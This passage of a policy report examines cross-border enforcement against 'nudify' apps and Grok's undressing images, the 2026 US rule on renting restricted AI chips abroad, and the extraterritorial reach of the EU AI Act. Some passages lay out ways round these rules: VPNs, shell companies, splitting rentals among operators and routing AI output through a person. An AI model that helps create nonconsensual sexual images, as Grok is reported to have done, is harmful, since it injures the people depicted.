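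Meta avoided one of Chiu's difficulties by suing the company in Hong Kong, where it was registered, so the court could enforce its own order. But Meta asked only for the advertising on its platforms to stop, so a complete victory would still leave the service running.

It might not stop the advertising either. Within a week, Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies to the same network. The network had described one of its products in the app stores as an AI companion that offered emotional support, while social media advertisements promoted it as a way to make nude pictures of real women. An order against one company does not automatically bind another that sells the same thing under a different name. Meta's other measure may therefore be more useful. Claims Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps*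 (2025) reports that Meta promised to share information with other technology companies about the advertisements and accounts it removed.

### Britain fines Itai Tech

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, used a narrower law against Itai Tech, the Online Safety Act, which requires providers of pornography to keep children out with effective age checks. This duty does not depend on whether the woman in the picture consented, so Itai Tech could have checked its customers' ages and continued to offer its service.

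Itai Tech chose to leave the British market. According to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), Ofcom opened the case on 9 May 2025, and the company blocked visitors with British internet addresses soon afterwards. It ignored a formal request for information in June and answered only after Ofcom had provisionally found against it in September. In November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for its lack of age checks and £5,000 for the late answer. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

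The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the £50,000 fine was low compared with the £1 million and £800,000 fines Ofcom had imposed on two other pornography companies for similar failings. The main reason seems to have been the block on UK users, which Ofcom said it had taken into account. This lets a service with customers abroad reduce its fine by giving up one country's customers and keeping the rest.

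Itai Tech paid Ofcom but was apparently not answering the court in California. The most likely explanation is that it was registered in Britain, where Ofcom could have pursued it. By contrast, the lawyer for 4chan, an American message board, told the BBC that the site had no intention of paying a £20,000 Ofcom fine. Registration gives Ofcom little leverage, however, if the owners can do without the company. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech had recently applied to be struck off the British register. Once a company no longer exists, Ofcom has to find whoever runs the site next.

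### Australia gets services to withdraw, and some come back

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent a formal warning in September 2025 to a UK-based company, which it chose not to name. Australians were visiting the company's services about 100,000 times a month, and students had used them to make sexual images of other students. The company then withdrew three services from Australia, according to eSafety. They later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

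This was a success by the regulator's standard, since the age checks should keep most children from using the services. But an adult who passes the check may still be able to make a fake nude image from a picture of another adult. The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban these services altogether.

A provider in Argentina did not reply at first when the regulator contacted it. Two months after new rules on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026, eSafety (2026) gave the provider 14 days to comply. If it did not, eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to remove links to the service. A month later, apparently the same service had blocked Australians, as had two associated services, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Visitors could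 still see a landing page but could not log in. The operators said they would stay offline in Australia until they had age checks.

An Argentine business probably did not fear an Australian court very much. It may have worried more about the threat to its search traffic, or it may have decided that Australia was not worth the trouble.

eSafety counted seven services, the most popular in Australia, that had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. That count does not show how many people stopped making the images. Australian traffic to the Argentine provider's service had risen sharply in the six months before eSafety acted, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month in March 2026. The first three services had withdrawn during roughly the same period. eSafety does not connect the withdrawals to the rise in traffic, but some users may have switched services.

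### What a country block protects

A country block checks each visitor's internet address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from. A user can get round it with a virtual private network, which makes the connection appear to come from another country. Many teenagers know how to do this, though a block will still put off people who are merely curious.

The block also restricts the user, while the harm falls on whoever is in the photograph. If a service blocks Australia, someone in Canada can still upload an Australian woman's picture. The Italian order against ClothOff has the same limit. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) reports that on 1 October 2025 the authority declared the service's handling of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted it for Italian users.

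Even so, a block is more effective against undressing apps than it would be against Clearview, whose customers can search for a European face from the United States. The abuser in an undressing case is often a classmate who lives in the same town as the victim, so the same block applies to both. A block does much less against extortion by strangers, which the FBI has warned about, because the extortionist can be anywhere.

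A clinic at Yale Law School filed the New Jersey lawsuit in October 2025 for a girl whose classmates had used ClothOff on her photograph. The clinic wants the owners to delete every image and close the service, which would go further than a block. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* explains that even finding the defendants has been difficult.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and the resulting pictures appeared on X. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that just over half of these showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the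 EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Unlike ClothOff's owners, Musk's companies were easy to find and had a great deal to lose. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Two days later the British prime minister told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law.

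X then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the restriction applied to all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X also limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Payment records could help the police identify a user, but requiring a subscription does not stop the user from making the picture.

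X, the largest company involved, and Itai Tech, one of the smallest, both responded with a country block. Itai Tech withdrew its whole service from Britain, which left Ofcom with few further demands to make. X switched off only one function and kept its British users, advertisers and subscribers, who still give Ofcom leverage over it. X's announcement did nothing for countries without a suitable law and left each government to protect its own residents.

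Having assets in a country also gives a company a reason to fight its laws. When Minnesota banned companies from providing undressing tools, xAI sued in July 2026 to stop the law, with support from the US Justice Department. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that a federal judge refused in September to block the law while the case continued. xAI did not dispute that the state had an interest in curbing the images. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) agrees with xAI on free speech and calls the law very badly drafted. An operator in Minsk could ignore the law instead of challenging it in court.

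Regulators also acted against X late, after users had already made and shared the images, and a fine cannot remove the copies. Vergnolle, writing as an EU ban on undressing tools took effect in December 2026, asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it already had.

### Pressure on the companies in between

An undressing app needs other companies to bring it customers and money, and most of these companies are easier to reach than its owner. Some are large American firms with offices in every country that has complained. For example, ten of the eleven owners in San Francisco's complaint let customers sign in with a Google account. Google could stop this, but an operator can replace the Google sign-in in an afternoon with a form that asks for an email address, as the eleventh already did.

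App stores and social networks have had a similarly limited effect. Both major app stores removed ClothOff and most social networks banned it, according to TechCrunch, yet it remained available. These measures probably keep away people who would only have come across the service by accident, but they do little to stop people who are looking for it. Search engines matter more for that second group, so the Australian threat to remove links was serious.

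Advertising is a good target for enforcement, because a business that places 87,000 advertisements must be getting customers from them. But the platform earns money from the advertisements it fails to catch, and a false description can get a product past its checks. Meta had good reason to sue once journalists and researchers had publicised the problem, but a smaller advertising network that nobody was watching might prefer to keep the income.

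Cutting off cards and payment apps should hurt more, because many people who would pay by card will not bother to buy cryptocurrency. The San Francisco figures suggest that this has limits too. One site with an unknown owner, whose customers could apparently pay only in cryptocurrency, had more than 32 million visits in six months, the most of any site in the complaint. Many of those visitors may have used the free trial and never paid. Without revenue figures, it is impossible to tell how much the operator lost by not taking cards.

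Seizing a site's domain name stops people in every country from reaching it at that address. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of sites that published deepfake nudes, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. Those sites only displayed pictures, but a court could use the same method against a site that generates them if its domain were under American control. The owner can buy another name but will lose some customers with each move.

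Ofcom can ask a court for orders against several of these companies at once. These orders, which Ofcom calls business disruption measures, can require payment firms and advertisers to drop a service or internet providers to block it. Ofcom did not need them against Itai Tech, which had already left. They would be more useful against an operator that ignored both the fine and the regulator, and British internet providers could block a service without the operator's cooperation.

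The last supplier is whoever distributes the model. eSafety found that Australians had downloaded models from model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children. After the regulator raised this, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to prevent such misuse. It now has to enforce those terms or risk a penalty. The new terms should make the models harder to find, but they cannot remove copies people already have.

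Someone who runs such a copy on a home computer doesn't need a foreign operator, an app store or a payment firm, so none of this pressure works. But that person also loses the advantage of being abroad, because the local police can search the house and seize the computer if somebody reports the pictures and creating them is a crime in that country.

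## Restricted chips rented through foreign data centres

Chinese technology companies have rented American AI chips in Indonesia, Japan and other countries because the United States restricts the sale of those chips to Chinese buyers. Renting the chips broke no known Chinese rule. The companies wanted to avoid a foreign country's limits, whereas people in the earlier cases mostly wanted to avoid the law of their own country or of a country where they had customers. The United States has little power over a start-up in Shanghai but a great deal over the supply of chips, and in November 2026 it began to use that power against the data centres that rent them out.

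### Renting what a company could not buy

The chips are the processors that train and run large AI systems, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. To sell the advanced ones to a Chinese company, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. BIS used to refuse these applications by default, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips.

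A Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. Since November 2023 the requirement has applied to any firm, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters later asked whether this still applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

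But the company could rent access to the chips. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Japanese company could therefore buy the chips, install them in Japan and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. The chips stayed with a permitted owner in a permitted country, and only data crossed the Chinese border.

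Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 a Japanese cloud company agreed to rent 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip. Tan says such rentals were perfectly legal at the time, even when the chips were in the United States.

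Renting was therefore arbitrage, unlike smuggling chips into China, which is evasion. Investigators may have to distinguish between the two within a single company. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American authorities are investigating whether anyone used the company to get round export controls, and Malaysia is investigating its local unit. Megaspeed denies the allegations, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

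BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to its chip licences. Tan suggests that the government may have seen advantages in leaving rentals unrestricted, since they let it see what Chinese companies were doing and kept those companies as customers of American suppliers. In January 2025 the Biden administration took a limited step with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on different terms for different groups of countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

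### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

BIS regulated the supply of chips to data centres rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule uses the same test as the 2023 requirement, so it also covers Macau and all the embargoed countries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

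The headquarters test is harder to avoid than the test the American banks avoided by deleting guarantees from their swaps. A Chinese group can register a subsidiary in Singapore within days, but the subsidiary will still have a Chinese parent. The CFTC's 2016 margin rule also depended on the parent company.

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work and data as one system, even when the links are purely digital. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing such a system's chips among several buildings.

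The licence requirement also applies after the first sale. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and a year later offers most of them to a company in Beijing. The operator would then need a licence, even though the original sale was lawful, and so would a later owner who had no part in that sale. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has ruled out that exemption here.

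Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot send officials to Jakarta to disconnect a customer without Indonesia's consent, but it can block the operator's next shipment of chips. An operator that needs no more American chips has less reason to comply, but few data centre companies can plan to stop buying them while chips improve so quickly.

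Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 advice may therefore have to defend contracts they had good reason to think were lawful.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exception applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else, and it comes with reporting requirements. It may be difficult to police, because the same chips can run a language model and, as Tan notes, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run.

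Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will reach forbidden users. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence for new chips that will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

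BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. Companies involved could go on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. The United States would apply this pressure directly, by withholding chips that any country with a data centre industry needs, whereas grey-listing in finance relies on banks to apply it.

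### How many chips reach the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip's score varies with the length, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The newer B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 36,000. Both are far above 4,800, the TPP at which the main American control covers a chip on total performance alone, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025) explains.

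Dividing 12 million by these scores gives about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The table compares the threshold with the two rental deals, assuming that INF Tech's Blackwell chips were as fast as B200s.

| Chips | Approximate total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | Just over |
| 334 B200s | 12 million | Just over |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 times |
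| Tencent in Japan, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times |

Both deals are well above the threshold, so their suppliers would need a licence to continue the service. Tencent's supplier would need one even though Japan is not one of the five countries with added licensing, because the control on data centres applies worldwide.

The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model. Tan describes even INF Tech's 2,300 chips as orders of magnitude too few for that. But the threshold is generous for running an existing model. A server with eight B200s has enough memory for many large open-weight models, so 333 chips could run about forty copies at once, each answering many users. At the price in Tencent's deal, those chips would cost about $27 million. An undressing app or Nussbaum's election campaign would need only a fraction of them.

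The control also does not cover customers from other countries. A European who wanted an obedient AI system for fraud could rent 10,000 B200s in Malaysia without triggering the control, because it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they get, regardless of how they use it. BIS could in principle add conditions about customers' conduct to the licences that data centres in the five countries now need. But its stated concern is the military and intelligence use of AI by countries it considers a threat, so it has little reason to pursue an ordinary fraudster.

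### Ways round the rule

A supplier needs no licence under the data centre control if it does not know about a Chinese customer. But "knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

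A customer can make that investigation hard. Tan mentions virtual private networks and anonymous shell companies, which hide the real owner. If a company in Dubai with a nominee director rents 2,000 chips and lets a firm in Shenzhen use them, the contract and payments may show no link to China. This is evasion, since the rule covers indirect access, but someone has to discover it. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, that BIS is already short of resources for checking what happens to the chips themselves. Cloud companies would therefore have to do most of the customer checks, even though they lose revenue each time they turn a customer away.

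A company can also avoid the test lawfully by moving its real headquarters out of China and cutting its ties to any Chinese parent. Its founders and engineers could apparently still be Chinese. This costs far more than registering a subsidiary, and the Chinese government may object, but it might be worth doing for a young company with few assets.

Splitting the work among several suppliers is easier for a customer who only wants to run a model, because each copy can answer its own users without communicating with the others, whereas chips that are training a model have to exchange results constantly. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of eight unrelated operators and have more chips than INF Tech, while every operator stayed below the threshold, provided the operators had no other Chinese customers. BIS might argue that the customer's software had linked the data centres. But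 each operator might not know about the other seven, and without knowledge it needs no licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a prediction by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them overseas, which would suit this kind of splitting.

Data centres in the United States are another gap. Selling chips to a company operating inside the country is not an export, so BIS has few tools to control what happens to them afterwards. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan thinks these companies have preferred other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of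 Representatives has passed the bill, but it is not yet law.

Customers could also rent chips that are not American, but American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A processor from a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence even if no American company designed it. The main alternative is chips that China designs and makes itself. As of May 2026, according to Tan, Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so few foreign data centres could switch to them quickly.

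Smuggling is another option, and it may become more attractive as renting gets harder. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but the average price of those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI servers. This is good evidence of large flows through third countries, but it cannot show which shipments broke the law.

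Running a model abroad requires its weights as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but the new rule formally removed that requirement along with most of the earlier rule. This changed nothing in practice, because the government had never enforced the requirement, and it would not have covered open-weight models. BIS still controls chip exports. Controls on chips are probably easier to enforce than controls on weights, because a factory has to make each chip, while anyone with a copy of the weights can duplicate them in minutes. Without the licence requirement, a controller can send an obedient model to a small foreign data centre without breaking any American export rule written specifically for weights.

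### How suppliers and governments reacted

Businesses reacted well before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that the server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

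European privacy regulators have failed for years to collect money from Clearview, whereas BIS got results within three weeks, before it had punished anyone under the new rule. Manufacturers and banks did not want to risk their business with the United States. Some of their response may be temporary caution while companies work out what the rule means, and shipments may resume once BIS starts issuing licences.

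BIS may not have wanted the rule. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule. The department still has to run the licensing, and case-by-case review gives it plenty of room to be lenient.

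Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Mustaffa warns that projects relying on demand from Chinese firms may be at risk. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, advised operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements. But he wanted the United States to clarify how the rule applied to services for third parties, and said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally.

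Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim went further on 1 December, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on where American companies could send the chips they made there. But it would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as calling this the limit of what Malaysia would agree to. He was speaking mainly about manufacturing, and the American rule does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia, so it remains unclear from his remarks what his government would do about a data centre that kept a Chinese tenant without a licence.

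Singapore was more accommodating. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes the government as saying that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Neither country has passed a blocking statute like those other governments adopted against earlier American rules. A government that forbade its data centres to comply would cut them off from the chips they need.

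China has more room to retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, without specifying any. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for weapons and many other products. The two countries then suspended both measures for a year. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93%. This gives China leverage over American factories, much like the leverage the United States has over Malaysian data centres.

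Some analysts favour limits on China but object to how American politicians design them. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), for example, warned in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published just before the rule, that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests. Nvidia has long argued that broad access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that banning a chip's sale while allowing its rental makes little sense, and that Chinese companies have used rented chips to catch up with American competitors.

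The rule works best while Chinese chips are scarce and worse than American ones. Each new requirement gives data centres another reason to buy from China once they can, and Tan reports that the Chinese government is already pushing its technology companies to use domestic chips. If a data centre in Johor could buy all the processors it needs from China at a similar price, the threat to withhold the next American shipment would have little effect.

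## When the EU AI Act applies to an operator abroad

The European Union's AI Act can bind a company that has no office, staff or servers in Europe. Its rules depend mainly on what an AI system is for, whereas the American chip rule depends little on what customers do with their computing power. In principle, the Act could therefore reach the fraudsters and election firms that the chip rule does not cover.

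A company within the Act's scope may still have few obligations under it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cite an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the law, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as using manipulative AI in ways likely to cause significant harm, and most of these bans have applied since February 2025. It also sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, but these don't apply until 2 December 2027. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

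### Three connections with the Union

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies the Act covers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The table summarises the list from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

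| Clause | Who | Connection with the Union |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers, wherever they are based | They market an AI system or general-purpose model in the Union, or put a system into service there |
| (b) | Deployers | They are established or located in the Union |
| (c) | Providers and deployers based elsewhere | The output of the AI system "is used in the Union" |
| (d)–(f) | Importers, distributors, some product manufacturers, and representatives of foreign providers | Their part in supplying AI systems, or products containing them |
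| (g) | Affected persons | They are located in the Union |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed other parts of Article 2 but left this list alone.

Clause (a) follows ordinary product-safety law, and a provider can easily trigger it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), supplying a system counts whether or not the customer pays, and whether it is supplied as a download, a physical copy or online access. An operator in Minsk who sells an undressing service to customers in France is therefore marketing it in the Union. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators are likely to follow them.

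Clause (b) depends on where the deployer is. The guidelines describe "authority" over a system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. A company that uses contractors to operate a system on its behalf, under its responsibility and control, is still the deployer.

Clause (c) is new in this kind of law. Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* compares it to American long-arm statutes, which give courts power over out-of-state defendants. The clause can apply even if nobody sells the system in the EU and the company using it has never done business there.

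Bartylla argues that clause (g) does not add a fourth connection, although it appears to extend the Act to any AI system that affects someone in the Union. The European Parliament proposed the clause expressly for systems already on the Union market or in service there, and he finds no evidence that the negotiators meant to change its scope when they changed the wording. If he is right, the Act does not apply to an AI system abroad that harms someone in Paris unless the case also fits one of the first three clauses.

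### Output that "is used" in the Union

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the articles. Courts use them to interpret an article but not to override it. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page explains that clause (c) is meant to prevent circumvention and protect people in the Union. It describes a European company that sends data to a contractor abroad, which runs the data through a high-risk AI system and sends back the results. Nobody has marketed or used the system in Europe, so without clause (c) the company could benefit from the system without following the Act's rules.

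Clause (c) applies where the output "is used" in the Union, but the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose an undressing service blocks European visitors, but someone in Lyon uses a VPN to get round the block. The article covers the operator because the output has been used in the Union, even though the operator tried to prevent it. Now suppose a firm abroad generates fake news reports for German voters, but its servers fail before it can send them. The article does not apply, because nobody has used the output in the Union. Under the American effects principle, the firm's intention could have been enough for jurisdiction.

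According to Bartylla, the Parliament had put intent into the article, but it ended up in the recital after the final negotiations, for reasons he could not establish. He doubts that the change matters much for deployers, because most will know that they are using output in the Union, and he thinks awareness should suffice. It matters more for a provider, who may have sold the system to a customer in Brazil and not know where the results go. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that such a provider would have to foresee during development whether anyone will use the results in the EU. Bartylla thinks it would be disproportionate to hold providers liable once they have done everything reasonable to prevent European use. On that view, the operator who blocked European visitors has a good defence.

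Even if clause (c) brought that operator within the Act's scope, the operator may not have broken a rule. The July 2026 amendment bans undressing tools, but providers break the ban only by marketing a system or putting it into service, and the Act defines both with reference to the Union. An operator who had really withdrawn from Europe would arguably have done neither. The person in Lyon is the more likely offender, because the amendment also bans using a system to make such pictures.

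It is also unclear what counts as using an output. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examined how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They found no detailed test for this in the Act and little official guidance on harder cases, such as a dashboard that every company in a multinational group can see.

Bartylla proposes a three-step test for where an AI system's output is used. If the system controls a physical environment, such as the temperature in a server farm, its output is used where that environment is, even if people in Europe depend on the servers. If another EU law already regulates the activity and addresses similar risks, the output is used in the Union whenever that law applies to the activity. The GDPR and EU employment law would settle many cases this way. The location of the affected person would decide the matter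 only if neither of the first two steps applies.

The advantage of this test is that many companies already have to work out whether those other laws apply to them. But the second step stretches the ordinary meaning of "used", so a court that reads the word literally could reject that step.

### Why the output clause leaves out models

Clause (a) covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but clause (c) mentions only systems. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Clause (c) probably omits models because model weights produce no output until someone builds software to run them.

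Suppose a developer in Canada sells a general-purpose model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a hiring tool and sends rankings of applicants to an employer in Madrid. The Brazilian company falls under clause (c). The Act covers the Canadian developer only if it also supplies the model in the Union, as most large developers do. Publishing the weights for anyone to download may count as supplying the model there, since a supply can be free of charge. But the supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity", which might exclude a hobbyist.

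Some developers keep their most capable models for their own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that clause (c) could cover a foreign developer that runs such a system abroad and shares its output within the EU. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reaches a similar view but accepts that the question is open. It also argues that a general-purpose model counts as on the market once the developer has built it into an internal system, because a recital treats integrating a model into a system as placing it on the market.

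### What the Act excludes

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Nor does it apply to a system kept outside the Union if its output is used inside the Union exclusively for those purposes. The exclusion covers any type of organisation, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can rely on it. If the agency uses the same system for ordinary police work, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one product for both excluded and non-excluded purposes also has to comply.

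Clearview argued in Britain that it shared its foreign clients' exemption from privacy law, and the Upper Tribunal rejected the argument. The AI Act's national security exclusion would apply directly to a company whose system served only that purpose, regardless of its clients' status. But Clearview also serves police forces, and the exclusion does not cover law enforcement.

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that wants to test face recognition in the streets during carnival would normally have to comply, even if it recruited volunteers for the system to identify.

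Yew and colleagues worry that the exclusion for scientific research does not clearly rule out commercial work. They compare it to the exemption under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year in the name of research. Apollo Research reads the exclusion more narrowly, because the exclusion requires science to be the sole purpose and the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. On either reading, a firm would struggle to claim the exclusion for a live election campaign.

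Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money, and does not treat crime as purely personal. The person in Lyon who made a fake nude therefore could not rely on this exclusion if making it was a crime in France.

Foreign public authorities are exempt from the Act when they use AI under an agreement with the EU or a member state on law enforcement or judicial cooperation, provided their country adequately safeguards fundamental rights. The exemption does not cover a foreign government acting alone. Private companies that carry out specific tasks for exempt authorities may also be exempt. A European police force that receives the output must still make sure its own use of that output is lawful.

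The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The exemption therefore protects few of the uses that cause most concern.

### Putting a person or a program in between

Yew and colleagues divide avoision of the Act into three tiers: staying outside its scope, fitting into an exemption, and getting into a category with lighter duties. In the third tier, for example, a company might present a tool for schools, which could be high-risk, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. They cite an estimate that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, which gives companies a reason to try these methods. The methods most relevant to an operator abroad belong to the first tier.

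An operator can try to avoid the Act by running the AI abroad and delivering its output to a person there, who makes the decision that affects people in Europe. For example, a bank's analyst in Singapore reads an AI system's credit score for a customer in Milan and sends the Milan branch only a yes or a no. The bank can argue that it used the score in Singapore and sent a human decision, rather than an AI output, to the Union.

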